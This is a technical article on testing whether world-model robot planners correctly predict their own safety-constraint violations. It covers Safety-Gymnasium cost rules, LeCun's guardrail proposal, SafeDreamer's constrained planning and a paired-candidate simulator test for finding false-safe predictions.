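# Testing whether world-model planners predict their own constraint violations: simulated testbeds and their extension to video-trained models and real robots

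## What a world-model planner predicts and what a testbed can check

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an action. An agent can plan by using the model to compare many courses of action, then carrying out the one with the best predicted result. If the model also predicts a safety cost for each course, the agent can reject those that look dangerous before it moves. Researchers can check these predictions in a simulator, which tracks the exact position and speed of every object and can log each actual violation of the safety constraints.

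In a hypothetical example, a small wheeled robot must reach a goal marker in a simulated arena without entering any of several circular hazard zones on the floor. Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated safety tasks, contains arenas much like this. At every step, the robot's planner compares hundreds of action sequences, and every sequence it selects has a predicted cost of zero. The robot reaches the goal, but the simulator's log, computed from the robot's true coordinates, shows that it entered hazard zones three times. Each entry is a constraint violation, so the true cost of the run is three. An engineer with only the planner's records would have concluded that there were no violations.

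### How the planner chooses an action

An encoder turns the latest observation, such as a camera image, into a latent, a vector of numbers that represents the scene in the world model. The planner proposes candidate action sequences for the next *H* steps, and the world model predicts the chain of latents that each candidate would produce. The system reads a reward and a cost from each predicted latent. The reward measures progress towards the goal, and the cost here is 1 if the robot enters a hazard zone at that step and 0 otherwise. Their sums over the *H* steps are the candidate's predicted return and predicted cost. The planner picks a candidate with a high return and an acceptable cost. The robot executes only the first action or the first few, and then the planner repeats the process with a new observation.

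This is model predictive control, which engineers used with hand-written equations of motion long before anyone learned the model from data. Replanning makes it tolerant of error. If the robot drifts left of where the model predicted, the next observation shows the drift and the next plan starts from the observed position.

Finding a good candidate is a search problem. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, drive and turn, and the planner looks 12 steps ahead. One candidate is then 24 numbers, and even with only ten settings for each number there would be 10²⁴ candidates to compare. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which samples candidates and gradually concentrates on the promising ones:

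1. Assign each of the 24 numbers a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw, say, 500 candidates from these curves.
3. Score all 500 with the world model.
4. Keep the best 50, the "elites", and reset each curve to the mean and spread of the elites.
5. Repeat for perhaps five rounds, then execute the first action of the final mean sequence.

The basic method ranks candidates by a single score, so the designer has to decide how predicted cost affects the ranking. One choice is to subtract a multiple of the predicted cost from the predicted return. Another is to keep only the candidates whose predicted cost is within the limit and rank them by predicted return or, when too few qualify, to rank by lowest predicted cost instead. Averaging the elites in the last step can also produce an unsafe path. If half of the elites pass a hazard zone on the left and half on the right, their mean runs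 through the middle of it. Unless the planner scores that mean sequence separately, the robot may start on a path whose cost the planner never predicted.

### Cost limits and rules that must never be broken

Researchers usually state the robot's task as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost *c* at each step and a limit *d*, and asks for the policy π (the rule for choosing actions, which here means the whole planning loop) that solves

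$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d,$$

where *T* is the length of an episode and 𝔼 denotes the average over many episodes. Many papers also discount later rewards and costs.

The constraint applies only to the average across episodes. With *d* = 1, a robot complies if it enters a hazard zone once in every episode, or if it runs 99 episodes without entering one and then makes a hundred entries in the next. That may be tolerable if the cost represents gearbox wear, but it is not if the cost represents striking a person.

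If a rule must never be broken, the total cost must instead be zero in every episode. Setting the limit *d* to 0 is equivalent in theory, because costs cannot be negative. But a learned model tends to predict a small positive cost, such as 0.003, when the true cost is 0, so the designer still has to choose a threshold below which a prediction counts as safe. A small positive limit allows rare violations. When costs are whole-number counts, the probability of at least one violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected count, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most one episode in a hundred on average.

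Whether a robot complies with a limit is separate from whether its planner predicts accurately. The robot in the opening case might comply with an average limit of five entries per episode, even though its planner's prediction of zero was wrong.

### Three kinds of world model

**Latent models with a cost head** learn from the task itself. One network encodes observations into latents, a second predicts the next latent from the current one and an action, and small output networks called heads predict the reward and the cost from the latent. During training the simulator supplies the true cost at each step, so the cost head learns from labelled violations. SafeDreamer, a safety-oriented agent descended from the Dreamer family, is one example. The weak point is the latent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that two histories can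 look equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. If the latent merges the two histories, the cost head cannot distinguish them.

**Latent models built on pretrained visual encoders.** These models use an encoder already trained on large collections of images or video without safety labels. DINO-WM uses the image encoder DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2-AC uses a video encoder trained on about a million hours of footage. Developers then train a predictor of how actions change the latents. To plan, DINO-WM encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose final predicted latent is close to the goal image's latent. This objective has no safety term. Getting a predicted cost from such a model requires an added component that reads the cost from the latents, and experiments must determine whether the latents retain the necessary information,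 such as the distance between a gripper and a wine glass.

**Video generators** predict the future as images. Early robotics work used pixel prediction inside model predictive control, according to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A separate program has to compute the predicted cost by checking the generated frames for a collision or a spill. A person can also look at the frames, which is an advantage over a latent, but can easily trust them too much. The survey warns that a plausible-looking future does not show that the model has captured what the robot's action does. Yann LeCun, whose safety proposal comes next, rejects video generators as world models, arguing that they must predict every detail of noisy data (*World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, April 2026).

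### LeCun's guardrail claim

Yann LeCun has made the best-known case that planning with a world model can keep AI systems safe. The proposal goes back to a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which sketches an agent that plans with a configurable world model. One of the agent's modules computes a cost, part of which the designers build in. For a robot, LeCun suggests that this part could penalize excessive external forces and dangerous electrical or thermal conditions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that every module is supposed to be differentiable. A planner could then calculate how a small change in its actions would change the cost, and use that to improve a plan directly instead of sampling hundreds of candidates.

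LeCun later named the approach "objective-driven AI" and the built-in safety terms "guardrails". His examples in August 2025 included empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. The simple rules are much closer to what a simulator can score.

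The 2026 versions are more specific about where the guardrails go. In the Brown slides, guardrail costs apply to the predicted states along the way and the task cost applies to the final one, so a plan that ends well but passes through a forbidden state still incurs a penalty. AMI Labs, where LeCun is executive chairman, describes its aim as agents that plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun (2026) put the case most boldly in a June talk at ETH Zurich, also titled *World Models*. He said that a system built this way "can be made intrinsically safe" and that "you can't jailbreak a system like this", whereas developers can only fine-tune a large language model towards safety and users can always find a way round the fine-tuning.

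By October, LeCun sounded a little more cautious. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) that he told an audience in Seoul that objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this is not a simple technical task but maintained that engineering can solve it.

### Two statements inside the claim

The guardrail argument combines two claims that need different evidence, and both must hold for safety in the world. The first is that the planner selects only candidates whose predicted cost is within the limit. The second is that when the world model predicts a cost within the limit, the candidate's true cost is also within it.

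An engineer can check the first statement from the planner's code and logs, without a simulator. The statement can be false if the guardrail is a penalty subtracted from the task score, because the planner then trades one against the other. If a shortcut through a hazard zone improves the task score by 5 and the penalty for entering is 4, the planner takes the shortcut even though it predicts the violation. LeCun said at ETH Zurich that the system "has to obey and optimize the guardrail objective", but optimising a combined score guarantees obedience only if the penalty outweighs any possible gain in task score. A hard limit on the predicted penalty avoids this trade, though the planner then needs a fallback for when no candidate plan meets the limit.

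The second statement is harder to establish. The planner's own records are not enough, because they contain only predictions, and neither is high average accuracy. Suppose that 200 of the 500 candidates in one round cross a hazard zone and that the world model recognises 99 per cent of them. The other two are false-safe candidates, which the model predicts to be safe but which would violate the constraint if the robot executed them. If cutting across the zone is the quickest way to the goal, those two have the highest predicted return of all the candidates that appear safe, so the planner ranks them first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, noting that optimisation can favour the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The error rate that matters is therefore the one among the candidates the planner ranks highest, which can be far higher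 than the rate on a random sample.

The distinction between the two statements also affects the remark about jailbreaks. It may well be impossible to talk a planner out of a hard-coded cost limit. But an attacker who corrupts the camera image or the training data can bypass the limit, because the planner applies it to a predicted cost that is now false. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list published attacks at all six stages of their scheme, from data through prediction and planning to later model updates.

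A further premise, which neither statement includes, is that the cost covers the harms people care about. In a testbed, the experimenter writes the rules, and the simulator scores only violations of those rules. "Do not enter the circle" is easier to specify than "Do not hurt anyone", and passing every test of the first rule would show very little about whether a robot obeys the second.

A simulator is, however, close to ideal for checking the second statement. LeCun endorses the underlying method in general terms in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He says that an agent should act, observe the result and correct its model if the prediction was wrong, and that future systems should also predict how reliable their own predictions are. There is still no accepted way to apply that method to safety. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence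 Era* finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

Counting violations in ordinary runs, as in the opening case, shows that something went wrong but not which prediction failed. The robot executed only the first action of each 12-step plan before replanning, so it may never have carried out any plan to the end. The paired-candidate test avoids this problem by using a simulator. The experimenter saves the simulator's state, runs a complete candidate plan, records its true cost, then restores the state and runs the next candidate from the same start. Each predicted cost can then be compared with the true cost of the same twelve actions.

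## Choosing an environment and checking what its cost signal records

The paired-candidate test treats the simulator's cost as ground truth. If the simulator misses a collision, the test counts a false-safe candidate as a correct prediction, and later analysis is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The experimenter should therefore choose and verify an environment whose cost rule is simple enough to check.

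### Safety Gym's separate reward and cost

Many current cost rules go back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argued that task performance and safety need separate signals. If designers include safety in the reward as a penalty, they can't check in advance whether the penalty is the right size. A small penalty can lead to unsafe behaviour, while a large one may stop the agent from learning anything. Safety Gym therefore returns a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe interactions, and it lets the experimenter set the cost limit. This suits a test of planners because the experimenter can change the limit or the planner's penalty without changing what the simulator logs.

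Ray and colleagues proposed three metrics:

- the average return per episode
- the average total cost per episode
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps

The cost rate includes violations an agent commits during training. An agent that incurs a total cost of 50,000 over 10 million training steps has a cost rate of 0.005, or 5 per thousand-step episode, even if its final version incurs no cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. Only the two episode averages matter for a planner that has finished training, and neither involves a prediction.

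### What Safety-Gymnasium contains

Safety Gym depends on an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo and added robots, tasks and more realistic camera views. It also retuned two of the original robots, which used to oscillate, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable.

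The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane and has one control for driving and one for turning. Car steers by driving its two wheels separately, Racecar has a steerable front wheel, and Doggo and Ant walk on four legs. In the navigation tasks, the robot moves to a series of goals, pushes a box to a series of goals, presses the correct button among several, or circles an area without leaving a permitted strip. Most tasks come in three levels, and level 0 usually has no constraints.

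Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* sorts the obstacles into fixed objects, movable objects and objects that move by themselves. Pillars are large fixed cylinders, vases are light blocks that the robot can knock about, and gremlins travel along their own paths. Hazards are flat circles on the floor that a robot can drive through. They have no effect on the robot's motion, so a world model can learn about them only from sensor readings and cost labels.

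In the velocity tasks, robots such as Ant and a simulated humanoid earn more reward by moving faster but must stay under a speed limit. The main text of the paper by Ji and colleagues defines the cost as the robot's speed, but the appendix defines it as 1 when the speed exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Under the main-text definition, a robot would incur cost whenever it moved, so the appendix must give the intended rule. A quick run at a known speed will show which rule the installed code follows.

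A robot's observation can be a vector or an image. The vector combines motion sensors with a simplified lidar, which gives 16 directional readings for each type of object. A reading is 0 when no object of that type is within three metres and rises to 1 when one overlaps the robot. The simulator computes these readings from object positions, so they are cleaner than real lidar. The image is a colour picture, with or without depth, from a camera at the front of the robot. A hazard behind the robot appears in the lidar but not in the picture, so a model that plans from images needs memory to account for it. Some image tasks have their own scenery, such as Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne*, where the agent starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and incurs cost for touching a wall.

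Safety-Gymnasium also has multi-agent tasks. In *MultiGoal*, agents must reach goals of their own colours while avoiding hazards and each other, and in some velocity tasks, separate controllers move different parts of one body. Each agent has its own costs, and predicting them requires forecasting the other agents' behaviour, which is a good reason to start with a single robot.

At every step the environment returns six values: the observation, the reward, the cost, two flags for the end of an episode, and a record of extra information. The standard reinforcement learning interface omits the cost and returns only the other five, so general-purpose logging code may need changes. The example loop in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* adds each step's cost to a running total. It doesn't reset the total when a new episode starts, so anyone who extends the loop beyond one episode has to add a reset.

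### The cost rule in SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyPointGoal2

SafetyPointGoal1 is probably the best environment to start with. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the arena holds eight hazards and one vase, and the robot incurs cost only from the hazards. SafetyPointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the robot also incurs cost for touching a vase or setting one in motion. The simulator shuffles the layout for each episode within a square that is three metres wide in SafetyPointGoal1 and four metres wide in SafetyPointGoal2.

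The underlying hazard cost is graded. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* gives it as a constant multiplied by the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre, so it grows as the robot goes deeper. A default setting in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* then turns every cost into 1 or 0 and discards the depth. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains the resulting rule in code, with a hazard radius of 0.2 metres. If *p*ₜ is the robot's position on the floor after step *t*, and *h*₁ to *h*₈ are the hazard centres, the cost in SafetyPointGoal1 is

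$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert p_t - h_i \rVert \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot in the opening example incurred a cost of one for each entry. Under the Safety-Gymnasium rule, it would incur a cost of one for every step it spent inside, so a 40-step visit would result in a total cost of 40.

SafetyPointGoal2 adds two vase costs. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* lists one for contact and one for a vase that moves faster than a small threshold. (The contact entry reads "Gremlins", clearly an error for "vases".) A third cost, for the distance a vase has shifted, is off by default.

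Suppose a robot clips a hazard, bumps a vase and drives on. The table lists the cost of the same six steps under both tasks. In SafetyPointGoal2, each kind of cost is either 0 or 1.

| Step | Distance to nearest hazard centre | Vase | Goal1 cost | Goal2 hazard | Goal2 contact | Goal2 vase speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 m | at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 m | at rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
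| 3 | 0.09 m | at rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 m | robot pushes it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.24 m | still sliding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.35 m | at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The episode has a total cost of 3 in SafetyPointGoal1, where hitting the vase adds no cost. In SafetyPointGoal2, the total depends on how the software combines the columns. It is 4 if every step with at least one violation counts as 1, as in the Safety Gym experiments, and 6 if the columns are added. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation says that all costs are 1 or 0 per step, which could refer to each kind of cost or to their sum. The experimenter can find out by making the robot commit two kinds of violation in the same step, and should log each kind separately either way.

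Finding false-safe candidates requires a simulator in which violations occur, and they are common in both tasks. Eight hazards of this size cover about 11 per cent of the smaller arena, and ten cover about 8 per cent of the larger one. Ji and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and these agents averaged a cost of 48 per episode in SafetyPointGoal1 and 159 in SafetyPointGoal2.

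### Simulators that log other violations

Other simulators cover kinds of harm that the navigation tasks leave out, at the price of a more complicated true cost.

safe-control-gym is closer to control engineering. Ji and colleagues describe it as a tool for specifying constraints and for adding disturbances to a robot's inputs, states and inertia. The constraints are limits on measurable quantities, such as a maximum tilt, so the experimenter can log how close the robot came to a limit as well as whether it crossed it. The disturbances are useful too, because they show whether predicted costs remain accurate when the robot is heavier than the model assumes. However, a comparison table from Safety-Gymnasium lists safe-control-gym as having no image input, which rules it out for testing video-trained models unless someone adds a camera.

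Driving simulators log crashes and departures from the road. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a step that returns the standard five values, with the cost inside the information record, so a program that discards this record also discards every violation. CARLA's collision sensor reports the impulse of each impact, which lets users tell a parking bump from a motorway crash.

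Manipulation simulators can record joint angles and contact forces, but a benchmark's cost may not depend on the forces. Safety-Gymnasium includes tasks in which two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and the cost is 1 when certain joints of a forefinger leave a permitted range. In one version, the joint can turn 20 degrees either way but is permitted only 10. A catch that slammed the ball into the palm would have a cost of 0 if the finger stayed within its range. To test a force limit, the experimenter has to write a new cost, such as one that equals 1 whenever a contact force exceeds 20 newtons.

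Even then, the logged force depends partly on the simulator's settings. Many simulators let objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a spring-like force, so the peak force in an impact varies with the stiffness of the spring and the length of the time step. Before relying on a limit of 20 newtons, the experimenter should repeat some impacts with a shorter time step and check whether the same ones exceed the limit.

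The paired-candidate test also requires returning the simulator to an earlier state, which is complicated because some of that state is stored outside the physics engine.

| Simulator | Violations it can log | What the experimenter may have to add | What a saved state must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium navigation | Time in hazards, contact with objects, moving vases | Depth, force, closest approach | MuJoCo's physics state, the goal position and task timers |
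| safe-control-gym | Broken limits on states and inputs | Camera images, cluttered scenes | PyBullet's physics state, disturbances and random seeds |
| MetaDrive | Crashes, leaving the road | Severity of impact | The other vehicles and their controllers as well as the car |
| Manipulation scenes in MuJoCo | Contact forces, joint limits | A cost rule based on force | The physics state and the robot controller's memory |

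MuJoCo and PyBullet (the physics engine under safe-control-gym) can both save and restore the physics state. Safety-Gymnasium gives access to MuJoCo's model and data, but its base class lists no method that saves a whole task. In Safety Gym's *engine.py*, the goal's position is part of the model, not the changing physics data, so restoring only the data after the robot has reached a goal would leave the next goal in place instead of bringing back the earlier one. If no restore function works and the simulator is deterministic, the experimenter can reset with the same random seed and repeat the earlier actions.

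### Geometry or contact

The hazard cost depends only on the distance between the robot's centre and the hazard's centre, not on the robot's size. A robot whose centre is just outside the circle can have nearly half its body inside and still record zero cost, and a four-legged robot can do the same with a foot in the hazard. This matters for video-trained models because anyone who labels camera frames by eye will call such a frame a violation. The model's apparent error will then come from the difference between the labeller's rule and the simulator's.

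The radius also needs checking, because individual tasks can override the 0.3-metre default in *engine.py*. OmniSafe's code for the Goal tasks uses 0.2 metres. An experimenter who used the wrong value would misclassify every position in a ring 10 centimetres wide. To avoid this, the experimenter can read the radius from the running environment, place the robot at a few known distances and compare the logged cost with the formula.

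The costs for vases and pillars depend on contact, which the physics engine has to detect. According to comments in *engine.py*, vases sink slightly into the floor, by an amount that is hard to calculate and changes over time. Safety Gym therefore ignores vase speeds below 0.0001 metres per second, because an untouched vase might otherwise register as moving. Simulators can also miss a contact entirely. According to a comment in the source code of Genesis, a robotics simulator, bodies can pass through a thin wall when the collision grid is coarser than the wall. The code refines the grid to prevent this, but only up to a maximum resolution. A robot that passed through a wall undetected would incur no contact cost, and its path would look unusually efficient.

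The simulator deliberately records no cost for some contacts. In the Button task, the buttons disappear from the robot's sensors for ten steps after it presses the correct one, and touching a wrong button during that time incurs no cost. A world model that predicts a cost for such a contact is wrong by the simulator's rule, although its prediction may be sensible.

### What happens between control steps

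By default, Safety-Gymnasium runs ten physics steps for each robot action. If the software checks for violations only after the tenth step, it can miss one that starts and ends between checks.

Checking for hazards only once every ten physics steps misses very little. If those ten steps last 0.02 seconds in total and the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, it travels 3 centimetres between checks. It can therefore enter a circular hazard undetected only by cutting across the edge along a line shorter than 3 centimetres. If the hazard has a radius of 20 centimetres, that line goes less than a millimetre deep. The robot would have to travel at 20 metres per second to cross the whole hazard undetected.

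Collisions are more worrying because a robot may touch a pillar for only two or three physics steps before it bounces off, and a check after the tenth step would find no contact. A bumped vase would probably still be moving then and would incur the speed cost, but a pillar does not move, so the log would not record the impact.

Reducing the number of physics steps per action, which Safety-Gymnasium lists as ten by default, can show how much the log misses. With the number set to one and each action repeated ten times, the robot should move as before while the environment reports a cost after every physics step. The thousand-step limit on episodes also has to rise tenfold. If the two logs disagree about which candidates violate a constraint, the finer one should supply the true cost.

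### What an episode total hides

Ji and colleagues scored their agents against a limit of 25 on the average total cost per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a compliant agent may be in violation for up to 2.5 per cent of them.

Two robots can each incur a total of 25 in different ways. One brushes the edges of hazards 25 times, for one step each, and never goes more than a centimetre deep. The other drives into the middle of one hazard and stays there for 25 steps. Both comply, and we can't tell them apart from the total. If the hazard stood for a hot surface, the first robot would have a few marks on its casing, while the second might have caught fire.

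One way to tell them apart is the expected maximum consecutive cost (EMCC), which measures how long violations last. The experimenter finds the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, then averages these lengths over the episodes. The first robot scores 1 and the second scores 25. EMCC is easy to calculate from an ordinary log because it needs only the cost at each step.

Duration is an imperfect measure of severity, though. A robot that creeps along just inside the edge of a hazard for 25 steps also scores 25, while one that passes through the centre in 10 steps scores only 10. A violation-depth profile captures this difference by recording how far the robot is past the boundary at each step in violation. For a hazard, this depth is the radius minus the distance to the centre. The visit in the table has depths of 2, 11 and 4 centimetres. From the distribution of depths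 over many episodes, the experimenter can report the maximum or the share of violations deeper than, say, 5 centimetres.

Calculating the depth from the logged positions is safer than switching off the setting that turns costs into 1 or 0. Switching it off gives the depth in SafetyPointGoal1, apart from a possible scaling factor, but in SafetyPointGoal2 it would produce a meaningless sum of a depth in metres, a number of contacts and a speed in metres per second.

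Depth also helps diagnose a world model's errors. If the false-safe candidates are all less than a centimetre deep, the model may be slightly inaccurate about position, and a small safety margin might be enough. If some of them pass through the middle of a hazard, the model has probably missed the hazard altogether.

### Where episodes begin and end

The only listed end condition for Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks is the 1,000-step limit, so a robot that enters a hazard carries on and can accumulate hundreds of further violations. Other simulators can end an episode at the first crash, which caps crashes at one per episode. An average of 0.3 crashes per episode there means that 30 per cent of episodes ended in a crash, whereas an average cost of 0.3 in SafetyPointGoal1 might come from a single long visit to a hazard in a hundred episodes.

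To compare the two, the experimenter can record whether each episode contained any violation and when the first one occurred. The first violation is usually the most informative because what follows it may be unrealistic. A real robot that hit a pillar at full speed, for example, might not be able to drive on. If the simulation of a candidate stops at the fourth of twelve steps, the planner's predicted cost covers twelve steps and the true cost only four, so the experimenter has to compare them over just the first four steps.

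Some software starts a new episode automatically when the old one ends. According to OmniSafe's documentation, the observation returned at that point can belong to the new episode, while the true final observation is stored elsewhere. Pairing the new episode's observation with the old episode's last cost could label a safe scene as a violation, or a violation as safe.

Safety Gym checks that every new layout begins with a cost of zero, but a paired-candidate test often starts in the middle of a run, where no such check applies and the robot may already be inside a hazard. Every candidate from that state might then incur a cost at the first step, whatever the plan. Those states belong in a separate group for testing how quickly the robot gets out.

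### Hazards that nobody specified

All these checks establish only whether the log follows its rule, and the rule may leave out harms that matter. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not include every kind of constraint, particularly human-centred considerations when people and AI work together.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem, since a designer who can get a reward function wrong can also get a cost function wrong. They answer that developers could learn cost functions from human data, and that a learned rule, such as not striking people, would carry over from one task to another. Because writing a cost function requires someone to anticipate every unsafe behaviour, Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, instead train a safety model on a small number of labelled examples. They use it to estimate how much each step contributed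 to the outcome. This helps when people can recognise danger more easily than they can define it. In a testbed, however, the true cost would then come from another learned model, which would also make errors.

In SafetyPointGoal1, the robot can knock the single vase across the arena and the cost stays at zero, because the designers attached no cost to the vase. The simulator still computes the vase's position at every step, so an experimenter who saves all positions, speeds and contacts can later decide that vases matter and score the old runs again. That is a strong reason to log the full state and not only the cost. But the log can't be used to score harms that the simulator doesn't model, such as a scald from hot water spilled from the vase.

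## Recording the cost that the planner predicts

A paired-candidate test needs both the planner's predictions and the simulator's log, but planning software usually discards the predictions after choosing an action. The experimenter has to know how the planner computes its predictions to decide what to save. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that is a good example because it predicts cost with a learned head and was tested on Safety-Gymnasium.

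SafeDreamer has three variants. OSRP (online safety-reward planning) searches over candidates each time the robot acts. OSRP-Lag does the same and also penalizes cost with an adjustable weight. BSRP-Lag uses the world model only to train a policy, which then acts without any search, so it has no candidates to replay.

### How the cost head learns from logged violations

As the robot moves, SafeDreamer stores each observation, action, reward and true cost in a replay buffer. Training draws batches of 64 sequences from the buffer, each 16 steps long, and processes them as follows:

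1. The encoder compresses each observation into 48 discrete variables.
2. A recurrent network combines these variables with past actions into a running memory. The variables and the memory together form the latent.
3. Separate heads reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and the cost from the latent.
4. An optimiser adjusts the whole network so that the logged observations, rewards and costs become more probable, and so that the next latent becomes easier to predict.

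The cost term in the training loss is −ln *p*(*c*ₜ | *s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the latent and *p* is the probability that the head gave to the logged cost. If the robot was in a hazard, the term is 2.3 when the head gave that outcome a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 when it gave a probability of 0.9. Training on this term also updates the encoder, so the latent tends to retain the information that separates safe scenes from unsafe ones.

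The head is hard to train because violations are rare. If one step in 200 is a violation, a head that always predicts zero is right 99.5 per cent of the time. In SafetyPointGoal1, Huang and colleagues found that giving unsafe steps more weight in the loss could help reduce the cost. When they removed the observation-reconstruction term, the cost did not fall at all. They suspect that a latent which reconstructs the scene well also supports better cost predictions. That is plausible, but both experiments measured the robot's true cost, not the head's accuracy.

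For tasks with vector observations, SafeDreamer computes the cost from its reconstruction of the predicted observation instead of using the cost head directly. An audit of the cost head therefore has to use the image tasks.

### From imagined steps to one number

To score a candidate, SafeDreamer imagines *H* = 15 steps and reads a cost ĉ from each predicted latent. It then adds up the costs, with a small discount, and scales the sum to the length of an episode:

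$$\hat J^{\text{plan}} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat c_{t+k}, \qquad \hat J^{\text{episode}} = \frac{L}{H}\,\hat J^{\text{plan}},$$

where γ = 0.997 and *L* is the episode length. The candidate counts as safe if the scaled cost is below the limit, which Huang and colleagues set at 2 for image tasks.

With *L* = 1,000, a limit of 2 per episode allows a predicted cost of only 0.03 over a 15-step plan. A single violation predicted with certainty scales up to about 65, so the planner rejects the candidate plan. The limit therefore mainly allows for the small positive costs that the head may predict in safe states. Huang and colleagues explain that with a limit of zero, possibly no plan would qualify, and planning would become too conservative to converge.

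### How the search ranks candidates

SafeDreamer plans with a constrained cross-entropy method, using 500 candidates in each of six rounds. If fewer than a preset minimum meet the cost limit in a round, it ranks all 500 by lowest predicted cost. Otherwise it keeps only those that meet the limit. The OSRP version ranks these by predicted return, and the OSRP-Lag version ranks them by predicted return minus λ times predicted cost.

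The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of predicted cost lowers a candidate's score. Suppose candidate A has a predicted return of 5.0 and a predicted cost of 4, while B has a predicted return of 4.8 and a predicted cost of 1. At λ = 0 the planner chooses A. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 4.6 for A and 4.7 for B, so it chooses B.

OSRP-Lag uses a feedback controller to adjust λ after every training episode, raising it when the true episode cost exceeds the limit. Under the published settings, exceeding the limit by one unit of cost is enough to raise λ to its maximum of 0.1. BSRP-Lag adjusts λ using imagined cost instead.

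The predicted cost that OSRP-Lag uses to rank candidates differs from the one it compares with the limit, because the ranking also uses a cost critic, a network that estimates the cost after the 15 steps. After the last round, the planner draws a new action sequence from the final bell curves and executes its first action. The planner did not score that sequence during the search, so an experimenter auditing it has to compute the sequence's predicted cost separately.

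### SafeDreamer's results

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image-based tasks: SafetyPointGoal1, SafetyPointGoal2, SafetyPointPush1, SafetyPointButton1 and SafetyCarGoal1. The robot received 64-by-64-pixel images from a front and a rear camera. They trained each agent five times and evaluated it over ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

The baselines included three algorithms without a world model (CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag) and two safety-oriented agents that use one (LAMBDA and Safe SLAC). SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost, 94.3 per cent less than LAMBDA at a similar reward. An earlier version of the paper, with a slightly different set of tasks, reported that SafeDreamer's cost was 75.5 per cent lower than CPO's, 80.9 per cent lower than TRPO-Lag's and 89.9 per cent lower than PPO-Lag's. Those three algorithms had trained for 8 million steps, and SafeDreamer for one or two million.

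On the FormulaOne racetrack, SafeDreamer had an average cost of 0.43 and a reward of 25.3. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a cost of 56.36 and a reward of 32.2. But the SafeDreamer result came from BSRP-Lag, so it is evidence about a policy trained in imagination, not about a planner's search.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) later reran SafeDreamer as a baseline for their planner, SPOWL, using vector observations and 5 million training steps. The table compares SafeDreamer with TD-MPC2, a world-model planner that does not account for safety.

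| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| SafetyPointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| SafetyPointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| SafetyPointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| SafetyCarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| SafetyDoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |

SafeDreamer's cost was again low, but the robot achieved almost nothing in SafetyPointButton1 and SafetyDoggoGoal1. Huang and colleagues modified the vector observations in their own experiments to make the model easier to train, while the rerun used lidar. This may explain some of the difference in results.

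### Why low true cost does not validate the predictions

In Safety-Gymnasium a robot starts each episode in a safe place, and as Huang and colleagues point out, it can keep its cost down by staying there. Staying there tests few of its planner's predictions. At each decision SafeDreamer scores 3,000 candidate action sequences over six rounds, which gives 45,000 predicted step costs, and then executes one action. The candidates that would have crossed a hazard never run, so nobody learns whether the model predicted their costs correctly.

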